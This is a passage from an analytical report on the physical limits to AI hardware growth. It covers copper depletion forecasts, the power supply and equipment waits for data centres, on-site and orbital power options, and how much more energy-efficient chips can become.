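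Part of the older dispute was about how far ahead to look. In 1974 the economist Robert Solow showed that consumption could grow forever in a model where manufactured capital replaced natural resources easily enough. Herman Daly, an ecological economist who built on Georgescu-Roegen's work, objected that this ignored physics. According to Ayres, Solow replied that the model was meant for perhaps 60 or 70 years. Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, also complained that Daly had misunderstood the purpose of such models. An economy could grow for 70 years and still run short of metal after 500, so each side could be right about the period it had in mind.

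### The record of peak forecasts

Halloy and colleagues use forecasts of when extraction will peak to support the claim that metals are running short. In their 2025 paper, they forecast that extraction will peak within 30 to 50 years for copper and before 2100 for most other extracted elements. They judge that cadmium and selenium have probably peaked already. One of the paper's main sources is *Applicability of Hubbert model to global mining industry* (2022), which Halloy co-wrote with Riondet, Suchet and others.

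The model comes from the geologist M. King Hubbert, who used it in 1956 to forecast American oil production. It assumes that yearly output P depends on how much people have already extracted, Q, and how much they have still to extract:

P = Q·(K − Q) / (K·τ).

K is the total that people will ever extract, and τ sets the pace of early growth. Output rises almost exponentially at first, peaks when half of K is gone, and then declines. If cumulative extraction is Q₀ in year t₀, the peak comes at

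t₀ + τ·ln(K/Q₀ − 1).

For copper, Riondet and colleagues put τ at about 31 years and Q₀ at about 700 million tonnes in 2019. That value of τ corresponds to early growth of about 3% a year. The table below combines these values with Flanagan's figures for the copper still in the ground. Reserves are the part that companies could mine profitably now. Identified resources also include known deposits that are not yet worth mining.

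| Copper counted as available | Billion tonnes | Years left at current output | Years left if output grows 3% a year | Peak in Hubbert's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 0.98 | 43 | 27 | about 2029 |
| Identified resources | 1.5 | 65 | 36 | about 2043 |
| Identified and undiscovered resources | 5.0 | 217 | 67 | about 2080 |

The result depends heavily on K, which nobody knows. Riondet and colleagues found that a wide range of values for K fitted the history of copper production about equally well. Their resource-based estimate for the peak is 2083, somewhat later than the range in *The Physics of Sustainability*. But the logarithm in the formula limits how much new discoveries help. While K is large compared with past extraction, doubling it delays the peak by only a little over 20 years, because growing demand soon absorbs the extra metal.

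Past forecasts have a poor record. Hubbert's refined forecast put the peak in American oil production at 1969. Output did peak in 1970, but decades later it rose to new highs because companies learned to extract oil that his estimate of K had left out. Hubbert's figures implied that world production would peak shortly before 2000, and Ayres expected a peak near or soon after 2010, but world output was higher in 2019 than at either time. Phosphorus and manganese production stalled in the early 1980s, then rose sharply after 2000.

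Even a genuine peak need not mean that a material is running out. Strontium production rose and fell with that of cathode-ray tubes, the screens in old televisions, so falling demand probably explains its decline. Riondet and colleagues conclude that the model has limited predictive ability. They argue that a forecast peak shows roughly when present trends must change, but not whether scarcity, new deposits or lower demand will cause the change.

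Forecasts based on reserves go wrong because companies look for new ore only as they need it. USGS (2026) compares reserves to a working inventory. The world had about 280 million tonnes of copper reserves in 1970. Miners have since extracted about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million. *Long Term Availability of Copper*, by the intergovernmental International Copper Study Group (ICSG), reports that reserves have averaged 38 years' supply since 1960. Anyone who divided reserves by output at almost any time since then would have predicted that copper would run out in about four decades.

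Reserves can also shrink. In March 2025, Mining Journal reported that USGS had cut its figure for Vietnam's rare earths by 84%. Rising reserves do not prove that supply is unlimited, because some of the increase comes from counting poorer ore, which takes more energy and produces more waste per tonne of metal. The copper record is good evidence against using reserves to predict when a metal will run out, but weak evidence of how much ore there is in total.

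### Where substitutes exist

Substitution works best for copper, the metal that AI hardware uses in bulk. Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute in power cables, electrical equipment and cooling tubes, and optical fibre as a substitute in telecommunications. Aluminium, iron and silicon are among the 12 elements that make up over 99% of the Earth's crust, so there would be little danger of running out of materials for a data centre built mainly from them. It would need thicker cables and larger heat sinks, because aluminium conducts electricity and heat less well than copper.

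Metals used in small quantities for exact functions are harder to replace. A chip designer chooses a metal for a contact or a solder joint because of how it conducts, melts and resists corrosion, and a substitute may require a new manufacturing process. Refiners also recover much of the world's selenium and tellurium, and some of its silver and gold, as by-products of copper, lead and zinc ores. If copper mining declined because cable makers had switched to aluminium, supplies of these by-products could fall too.

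Ayres disagreed with economists who believed that every scarce material has a substitute. People can replace one building material with another, for instance, but they cannot do without building materials altogether. This objection is weaker for AI hardware because the metals it uses in bulk have abundant replacements. The case for a quantity limit is strongest for a few minor metals, and engineers would have decades to design around them.

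### When the limit could bind

Halloy and colleagues define a sustainable system as one that can last for millennia, whereas most AI forecasts cover a few years or decades. They also argue that climate change, waste and biodiversity loss are often more immediate threats than depletion.

If the stock of hardware levelled off, metal could last a long time. Suppose data centres kept using the 500,000 tonnes of copper a year projected for 2030, and could draw on 2% of today's reserves, matching their projected share of demand. Without recycling, that copper would last 39 years. With 90% recovery from retired equipment, it would last about 390 years, and 2% of all identified and undiscovered resources would last about 2,000 years. Doubling the equipment's service life would double these periods, because owners would replace it half as often.

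Growth shortens these periods drastically. If data centres' use of copper rose 1.6-fold a year from 2030, in line with the rough estimate for the number of chips, their cumulative use would exceed today's reserves by about 2045. But by about 2038 they would need as much copper each year as all the world's mines now produce, and by 2045 they would need 25 times as much. Unless mining expanded at an unprecedented pace, limited yearly output would stop this growth years before the ore ran out.

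## Electricity as a limit on running and replacing hardware

A processor needs electricity for as long as it runs, whereas the metal in it is supplied only once. A shortage of memory or packaging limits how many new chips can be made, while a shortage of power limits how many chips can run at once. An owner with no spare power can run a new chip only by switching off an old one.

The computing power that a site can run is

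C = W · f · e,

where W is the site's electricity supply in watts, f is the share that reaches the AI chips, and e is the number of operations a chip performs per joule. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts f at only about 40%. A chip that draws 1,000 watts therefore needs about 2,500 watts of site power, and a one-gigawatt (GW) site can run about 400,000 such chips.

Cooling and conversion losses explain only part of the gap. Engineers measure them by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so these losses take 17% to 29% of a site's power. The rest of the gap, 31% to 43% of the site's power, goes to ordinary processors, network switches and other equipment around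 the AI chips.

Older data centres waste more electricity, with a PUE of 1.5 to 1.7 according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Cutting PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 would let the same supply run a third more computing equipment, but much of a building's efficiency depends on choices made before construction, such as its location and cooling system. Some new designs distribute power as 800-volt direct current instead of 400-volt alternating current. This removes some conversion steps, and doubling the voltage lets a copper cable a quarter of the size carry the same power.

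### How much power AI uses

According to Epoch AI, AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds consumed 485 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 55 GW. It expects them to consume 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

Forecasts for AI alone differ more. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption by 2030, to an average of 53 GW. That is about 25% growth a year, half the rate of 2025, and the IEA cites bottlenecks as a reason to doubt faster growth. Epoch AI, working with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), judged that more than 100 GW of AI capacity was plausible by 2030. The figures differ partly because the IEA's is for average consumption and Epoch AI's is for capacity. If AI sites used 75% of their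 capacity on average, as the large cloud sites that EPRI examined did, the IEA's forecast would correspond to about 71 GW of capacity.

The largest operating site appears to be the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it could supply about 1,037 megawatts (MW) to its computing equipment, compared with 946 MW for Colossus 2. About a fifth of such estimates miss the true value by more than a factor of 1.4, so Colossus 2 may be the larger site.

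In September 2026, Epoch AI found that since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single site had grown 2.3-fold a year (doubling every ten months) and the record for computing capacity 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months). Dividing the second rate by the first gives 43% more computing per watt each year, close to the 40% annual improvement Epoch AI reports for leading AI chips.

The record for power at a single site may grow more slowly from now on. Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the largest on Epoch AI's list of projects under construction, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If nobody builds a larger one by then, the record will have taken about 16 months to double.

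A single training run could soon need more power than any of these sites can supply. Its power demand grows at the rate of

(growth in computation) / (growth in chip efficiency × growth in training time).

The largest training run's power demand grows 2.8-fold a year, with computation growing 4.5-fold, efficiency 1.4-fold and training time 1.15-fold. Epoch AI and EPRI put the likely range at 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold, which would bring the largest run to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. This is a forecast of demand, and they did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power. The largest American power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, but Ostrovsky (2026) points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that developers could spread a run over several sites linked by optical fibre.

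### Waiting times from power station to data centre

Most of the waiting times below come from the IEA. The construction time comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the longest transformer wait comes from pv magazine (2026).

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years on average, up to 4 in the United States |
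| Site construction | under 2 years for the largest sites |

A developer can work on these steps at the same time, so the site can open once the slowest one is finished. A company that starts everything today could finish its buildings in 2028 and then wait until 2031 for a turbine.

Waits for gas turbines have more than doubled from about two years during the pandemic. Mitsubishi Power is signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034 (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026), and GE Vernova is taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Siemens Energy, which has a backlog of nearly 70 GW, quotes three years or more (Penrod, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026).

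The leading producers can make a total of 50 to 60 GW of gas turbines a year, so the GE Vernova and Siemens Energy backlogs alone equal more than three years of output from all the leading producers. Mitsubishi Power estimates annual demand at more than 100 GW. The producers are expanding, but Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). New nuclear designs will add little power before 2035, since the IEA expects the first commercial small reactors around 2030.

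Data centres are only one cause of the turbine shortage. Buyers in the United States ordered about 54 GW of turbines in 2025, and the IEA could trace only about 10% of that capacity directly to data centres. Utilities ordered many of the rest, partly to supply data centres through the grid. Buyers outside the country accounted for nearly 60% of the world market. AI companies could therefore get more turbines by outbidding other customers, much as they can with logic wafers.

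Transformers change the voltage between power stations, the grid and data centres. American demand for transformers that connect power stations to the grid rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, according to pv magazine. In mid-2025, the average wait was 144 weeks for these transformers and 128 weeks for other large power transformers, according to a survey reported in Power Magazine. Waits of up to four years were reported in 2026, but that maximum does not prove that the average has risen. Siemens Energy's planned 50% increase in transformer production capacity would take until 2030.

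Grid connections take longest where many projects apply at once. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Many of these projects will never go ahead, but the grid operator still has to study them. Some operators now require larger deposits or connect the projects that are ready first.

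Whether chips or power will limit AI more is unclear. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. With a PUE of 1.2, those servers would need 30 GW of site power, less whatever retired machines free up. Supplying all of it with gas would take more than half of the leading turbine makers' output, though wind, solar and existing plants will supply a good deal. The tighter limit probably differs by region, because chips are easy to ship to wherever power is available.

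### Replacing chips under a fixed power supply

If a site's power supply stopped growing, its computing power could still grow through replacement. Suppose chip efficiency rises 40% a year, every chip lasts L years, and each year's purchases draw the same amount of power. The average efficiency of the site's chips, relative to the newest, is then

(1 − 1.4^(−L)) / (L · ln 1.4).

| Service life | Average efficiency relative to newest chips | New hardware needed each year (5-year life = 1) | Computing from the same power (5-year life = 1) |
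|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 73% | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| 3 years | 63% | 1.67 | 1.30 |
| 5 years | 48% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 years | 35% | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Shortening the hardware's life from five years to three gives 30% more computing from the same electricity, but requires 67% more new hardware every year. Once either replacement schedule is established, the site's computing power grows 40% a year for as long as chip efficiency does. Epoch AI found that efficiency improved more slowly, by 26% a year, in a broader set of GPUs. At that rate, the shorter life would give only 22% more computing for the same extra hardware.

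A shortage of power favours replacing chips early, while a shortage of chips favours keeping them longer. When both are scarce, service life depends on the ratio of available power to the power needed by each year's new chips. If data centres could supply 100 GW to AI servers and factories made enough new servers each year to draw 20 GW, five years of output would use all of that power. After that, each new server would replace a five-year-old one. Doubling chip production without adding power would cut service life to two and a half years, and adding power without making more chips would lengthen it.

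Without extra power, owners have to switch off old chips to run new ones, and the lost output offsets part of the gain. A five-year-old chip does 19% as much computing per watt as a new one, so switching it off offsets about a fifth of the new chip's output. For a two-year-old chip, the share is 51%. Most of the world's AI hardware is less than two years old, so if power supply stopped growing today, owners would soon have to switch off fairly young chips. A power shortage would therefore sacrifice more computing now than it would if the hardware were older.

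Old buildings may also be unable to house new chips. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and expects another fourfold rise by 2027, when one rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. An air-cooled hall designed for older servers may have enough electricity for such racks but no way to remove their heat. Its owner would have to install liquid cooling and new power equipment, which would make replacement more expensive and take the site out of use temporarily.

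### The energy used to make chips

Rough calculations suggest that making a chip takes only a small fraction of the energy it later uses, so replacing chips early could save electricity.

Two of the best-known uses of energy in chipmaking are silicon purification and lithography. A blank 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams. Purifying its silicon takes about 360 kilowatt-hours, based on the figure of 2,800 kilowatt-hours per kilogram from Halloy and colleagues. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine draws somewhat more than a megawatt. If it averages 1.2 megawatts and processes 58,000 finished wafers a year, it uses about 180 kilowatt-hours per wafer. With 20 accelerators per wafer, the two steps use 27 kilowatt-hours for each accelerator's logic, about what a 1,000-watt chip uses in a day.

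That leaves out the memory, the silicon lost in sawing, and the rest of the factory, including the pumps, etching machines and clean-room air conditioning that run day and night. Carbon figures give a rough check on the total. Nvidia's data imply that manufacturing an H100 emits about 164 kg of CO₂-equivalent. If all of those emissions came from electricity that emits half a kilogram per kilowatt-hour, roughly the average on Taiwan's grid, making the card would take about 330 kilowatt-hours. An H100 running at its full 700 watts uses that much in 20 days, and about 90 times as much in five years.

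Some of the emissions come from gases and materials instead of electricity, and some suppliers use cleaner power, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Even if the true figure were five times higher, manufacturing would take about 5% of the energy the chip used over five years at full load. On the central estimate, replacing chips every three years instead of five would add about 44 kilowatt-hours a year per chip, less than 1% of the chip's annual consumption.

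Making 20 million cards a year would take 6.6 terawatt-hours, or a continuous 0.75 gigawatts. The supply of electricity to data centres is therefore a much tighter limit than the energy for manufacturing, although chip factories are concentrated in a few places, such as Taiwan and South Korea, and depend on the grids there.

### On-site gas

Developers who cannot get a grid connection can build their own gas-fired power station, sometimes very quickly. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. The largest project of this kind so far, in Tennessee, began with more than 400 MW of turbines and used fewer once it had a grid connection.

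High fuel and equipment costs do little to deter on-site power generation, because idle AI hardware costs much more. The IEA estimates that reliable on-site power in the United States costs $180 to $220 a megawatt-hour if each turbine is available 85% of the time, while large industrial users in Texas pay as little as $60 for grid power. The difference is at most about $1,400 a year per kilowatt. An AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $8,000 to $10,000 a year over five years. Getting finished hardware running two months earlier would therefore cover the extra cost of on-site power for about a year.

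Reliability is a harder problem, because turbines need maintenance and sometimes fail. If each turbine is available 95% of the time and failures are independent, ten 100 MW turbines would all be available only 60% of the time, and a 1 GW data centre with 15 of them would be short of power for about 28 minutes a year. The IEA finds that sites generally need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their demand. A break in a site's only gas pipeline would still stop every turbine.

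The usual reliability target, 99.999% or better, allows about five minutes of power interruption a year. That may be stricter than AI training requires. Meta's Llama 3 training run had almost eight unexpected interruptions a day from causes other than power cuts and still finished. Developers who accepted more power cuts could build fewer spare turbines, though customers using a finished model would notice the interruptions.

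The power demand of AI computing also changes too fast for a turbine to follow. The IEA describes one block of a data centre whose demand rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, while a typical fast-starting turbine can change its output by about half its capacity in a minute. Batteries and capacitors have to cover the difference. Turbines can also harm people nearby. Ostrovsky reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI installed turbines.

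Most of the planned on-site capacity does not yet exist. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 projects with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, 75% of that capacity was still at the pre-construction stage, down from nearly 90% a year earlier, and only about 5% was complete. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site capacity by 2030, enough to meet 9 to 20 GW of demand after allowing for spare turbines. On-site gas is therefore likely to help some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they then have to wait for turbines.

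### Solar power with batteries

Solar power avoids the wait for turbines but needs a lot of equipment for each gigawatt of steady supply. At a sunny site where panels average 25% of their rated output, supplying 1 GW around the clock takes at least 4 GW of panels. If the panels produce little for 16 hours a day, batteries must store at least 16 gigawatt-hours, and more to cover losses and cloudy weeks. Ostrovsky notes that battery systems typically run down after a few hours.

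The IEA finds that wind, solar and batteries can cover up to 80% of a data centre's demand hour by hour at a cost similar to ordinary renewable contracts, which match demand only over a whole year. Covering nearly every hour costs more. The remaining 20% is a serious obstacle for a developer without a grid connection, because a site that must never stop needs enough gas turbines to run through a windless night. Solar panels therefore save fuel but hardly reduce the number of turbines.

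Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. But the contracted power may be generated far from the data centre and at a different hour from when it is used, so data centres often still run on gas or coal power from the local grid. Batteries could also become harder to get, because China has about 99% of the manufacturing capacity for the type that most large storage projects use.

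### Flexible demand

Grids must be large enough to meet demand in the few hours when it is highest, and much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that cut its consumption during those peak hours could use existing power stations for most of the year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American data centres could draw on 76 GW of spare capacity if they gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Faults made the servers of the Delta supercomputer unavailable for about twice as long.

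On this estimate, flexibility looks like the cheapest response, since a site would lose very little computing and need no new turbines. But spare generating capacity elsewhere in the country does not help a site whose local lines or transformers are full. Operators would also have to pause work safely at short notice, and grid companies would have to trust them to do it. Ostrovsky observes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

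A few grid operators now offer connections that let them cut a customer's supply when the grid is strained, and the IEA expects longer-duration batteries at data centres to grow from about 5 GW to 20–25 GW by 2030. With those batteries, a site could draw less power from the grid for a few hours without stopping its chips.

### Data centres in orbit

A few companies propose to put AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is stronger and, in a suitable orbit, almost continuous. A solar panel there could produce about five times as much energy a year as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and would need little storage and no grid connection. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025, and Google announced plans that month to launch two prototypes with its own chips by early 2027. Starcloud's satellite can test whether a chip works in orbit, but its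 power demand is about a millionth of New Carlisle's.

A data centre in space can lose heat only by radiating it away. An ideal flat radiator at 50°C emits about 1,230 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a 1 GW data centre would need at least 0.8 square kilometres of radiator, as well as about 3 square kilometres of solar panels. If the chips, panels and radiators together weighed 10 kg per kilowatt, an optimistic assumption, they would total 10,000 tonnes and need 100 launches of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes.

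Replacing hardware would be harder in orbit than on the ground, because technicians could not easily swap a failed or outdated chip. If satellites lasted five years, keeping each gigawatt in orbit would take 20 such launches a year. A power station on the ground can supply several generations of chips, whereas a satellite's solar panels and radiators would normally go out of use along with its processors. Orbital data centres would also need the same scarce memory and packaging as those on Earth.

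## How much more efficient chips can become

Owners replace working processors mainly because new ones do more computing for the same electricity and money. If chips stopped improving, owners would have little reason to replace one before it failed. Present chip technology could probably become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, and physics would allow far greater efficiency with different technology. But some of the improvements behind recent chips cannot be repeated.

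### Where the gains come from

A chip uses energy whenever it switches a transistor or charges the attached wires. Smaller transistors hold less charge and sit closer together, so each operation takes less energy and more transistors fit on a chip. But transistors are now shrinking more slowly. The Epoch AI study *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If transistors shrank by that proportion in both length and width, about 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area.

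Lower-precision arithmetic also makes chips more efficient. A simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the circuit to about a quarter of its size. The practical gain is smaller. An H100, for example, performs 8-bit operations only twice as fast as 16-bit ones. AI chips have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, then 8 and now 4 bits. Each halving is a one-time gain, and only two more are possible, because the second would leave a single bit.

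Better layout is also largely a one-time gain. GPUs let many arithmetic units share the same control circuits, and Nvidia's Tensor Cores do little except the matrix multiplications that AI models need. Once a chip is this specialised, designers have less overhead left to remove. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. After allowing for circuits that serve other purposes, they estimate the overhead at around tenfold, and some of that is unavoidable.

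Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, has been a more repeatable source of improvement. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, it rises two- to threefold with each GPU generation, but latency, the delay before data arrives, has not improved. Further bandwidth gains depend on more or faster high-bandwidth memory, which is already one of the scarcest components.

### Why capacity for agents grew faster than arithmetic

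Memory helps explain why the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The estimate of agent capacity uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), which counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

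Agents depend heavily on memory because each step of a task adds text that the model has to take into account in the next. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Faster memory helps only until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again, so agent capacity cannot outgrow raw computing capacity at this rate indefinitely, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. The gain also depends on the task because, as *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out, agent workloads vary widely in how much arithmetic they need per unit of memory bandwidth.

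Tests of whole systems show even larger gains. The testing company Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding tasks and counts how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt while meeting speed targets. On this benchmark, Nvidia's GB300 system performed 20 times as well as the Hopper generation (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*). In Nvidia's own measurements, its next system, Vera Rubin, had up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agent work (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*).

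A chip's arithmetic became less than 30 times as efficient in one generation, but speed targets can magnify the difference between systems. If the older system can barely reach the required speed while serving one agent, one twice as fast may be able to serve many agents together. The gain is real for customers who need that speed, but it would be smaller for those who can wait for the results.

### Power, wires and heat

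For decades, smaller transistors brought higher speed at no extra cost in heat. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C · V² · f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues showed what happens when engineers shrink every dimension by 30% and lower the voltage in proportion. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 70% of their old values, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power halves, and so does its area, so each square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat as before.

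This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with size. A transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and reducing its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on, by 60 millivolts can raise that leakage as much as tenfold at room temperature. At a fixed voltage, the same 30% shrink doubles the heat per square millimetre if the chip runs at the higher speed, and raises it by 40% if the speed stays the same. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, note that the resulting heat limits clock speeds. Ho and colleagues report that computing per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 but has since taken about 2.7 years to double.

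Wires have benefited less than transistors from miniaturisation, because a millimetre of wire needs about as much charge as it did before. Moving data has therefore become expensive relative to arithmetic. Ho and colleagues give these illustrative figures, in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules):

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
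| Reading one bit from DRAM | about 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules, about as much energy as 530 arithmetic operations. A chip is efficient only if it uses each number many times before fetching another, for instance by serving many users at once. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a research plan by academics and chip-company engineers, says that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it.

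Stacking memory directly on top of the processor shortens the wires between them but makes the heat harder to remove. An H100 draws 700 watts, and its logic die measures 8.14 square centimetres. If most of the heat comes from that die, each square centimetre gives off up to 86 watts, roughly ten times as much as an electric hotplate. Heat from the lower layers has to pass through the layers above, so engineers may have to run stacked processors more slowly.

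### Landauer's limit

Even a perfect chip of the ordinary kind would use some energy, because erasing information produces heat. To erase a stored bit, a circuit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so two possible states become one. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit therefore lowers its entropy by k·ln 2.

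By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least the same amount. Heat Q released at temperature T adds Q/T of entropy, so Q/T must be at least k·ln 2. This gives Landauer's limit:

Q ≥ k·T·ln 2.

At room temperature (300 kelvin), erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Cooling the chip lowers this minimum, but the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

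Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this limit into operations per joule. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases about 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds the total to ten bit erasures per FLOP. This gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above its figure of 10¹³ for today's chips. The H100's rated 8-bit speed gives about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, which would make the gap 7 OOMs for that chip.

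Ten erasures is too few for an ordinary circuit. Ho and colleagues give the example of a simple 4-bit multiplier, which has 16 gates that combine pairs of bits, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. An 8-bit integer multiplier of the same design would have 64 gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. Each gate produces one bit and each adder produces two, so the circuit produces 176 bits and overwrites them all during the next operation. At 176 erasures, the limit falls to about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, which is 5.3 OOMs above Forethought's figure for today's chips.

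A practical transistor also needs much more than the minimum energy, or random thermal motion would keep flipping its bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that the lowest workable energy per switch is between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit. At the lower figure, the 8-bit multiplier could become about 4.3 OOMs more efficient. To approach 6.5 OOMs, engineers would need circuits that avoid erasing most intermediate results, a form of reversible computing.

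### The 200-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. They calculated the minimum energy of one 4-bit operation as

E = Q·N + c·l·n·V².

The first term is the energy per transistor switch, Q, multiplied by the number of switches, N. The second is the energy needed to charge n wires of average length l and capacitance c per metre at supply voltage V. The formula omits leakage because modern transistor designs have made it small.

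| Quantity | Assumed range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches (N) and wires (n) per operation | 30 to 3,000 each |
| Average wire length (l) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wire capacitance per metre (c) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower bound of 30 switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any one time. The upper bound allows for control circuits and other overhead. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw, which gave a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per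 joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

The estimate is very uncertain. Its standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the central range runs from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. It also depends on how energy use is converted between precisions. If energy rose only in proportion to the number of bits, the same calculation would give a higher figure of about 840-fold. However, the calculation covers only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, and AI chips spend much of their energy fetching data from memory. The headroom for a complete AI system could therefore be smaller, unless designers find a way to move data with much less energy.

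If efficiency improves by a fraction r each year, a G-fold gain takes ln G / ln(1 + r) years. The table uses the annual improvements that Epoch AI reports, 40% for leading AI chips and 26% for a broader set of GPUs.

| Headroom | Years at 40% | Years at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | 11 | 16 |
| 200-fold | 16 | 23 |
| 1,000-fold | 21 | 30 |
| 5.3 OOMs | 36 | 53 |
| 6.5 OOMs | 44 | 65 |

The 200-fold headroom is measured from the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, so if efficiency improved 40% a year, chips would reach the limit around 2038. Improvement would probably slow gradually as chips approached the limit, which would weaken the reason to replace old ones. At 10% a year, a five-year-old chip would do 62% as much work per joule as a new one, compared with 19% at 40% a year.

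A limit on efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if the chip were free, computing with it would be only 11 times cheaper unless it also became more efficient or electricity prices fell.

### The case that useful gains are nearly over

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers argues that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, helped develop low-precision methods that many AI developers use. Dettmers writes that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that later progress came from features designers could add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, dedicated hardware for moving data, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

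Dettmers thinks 4-bit formats are already close to the best possible, so any further change would trade speed against memory use. Shrinking transistors helps arithmetic more than it helps data movement, and chips already devote most of their area to memory. More arithmetic units would therefore sit idle waiting for data. Dettmers expects some further gains from faster memory, better packaging and rack-level design, but thinks those from racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

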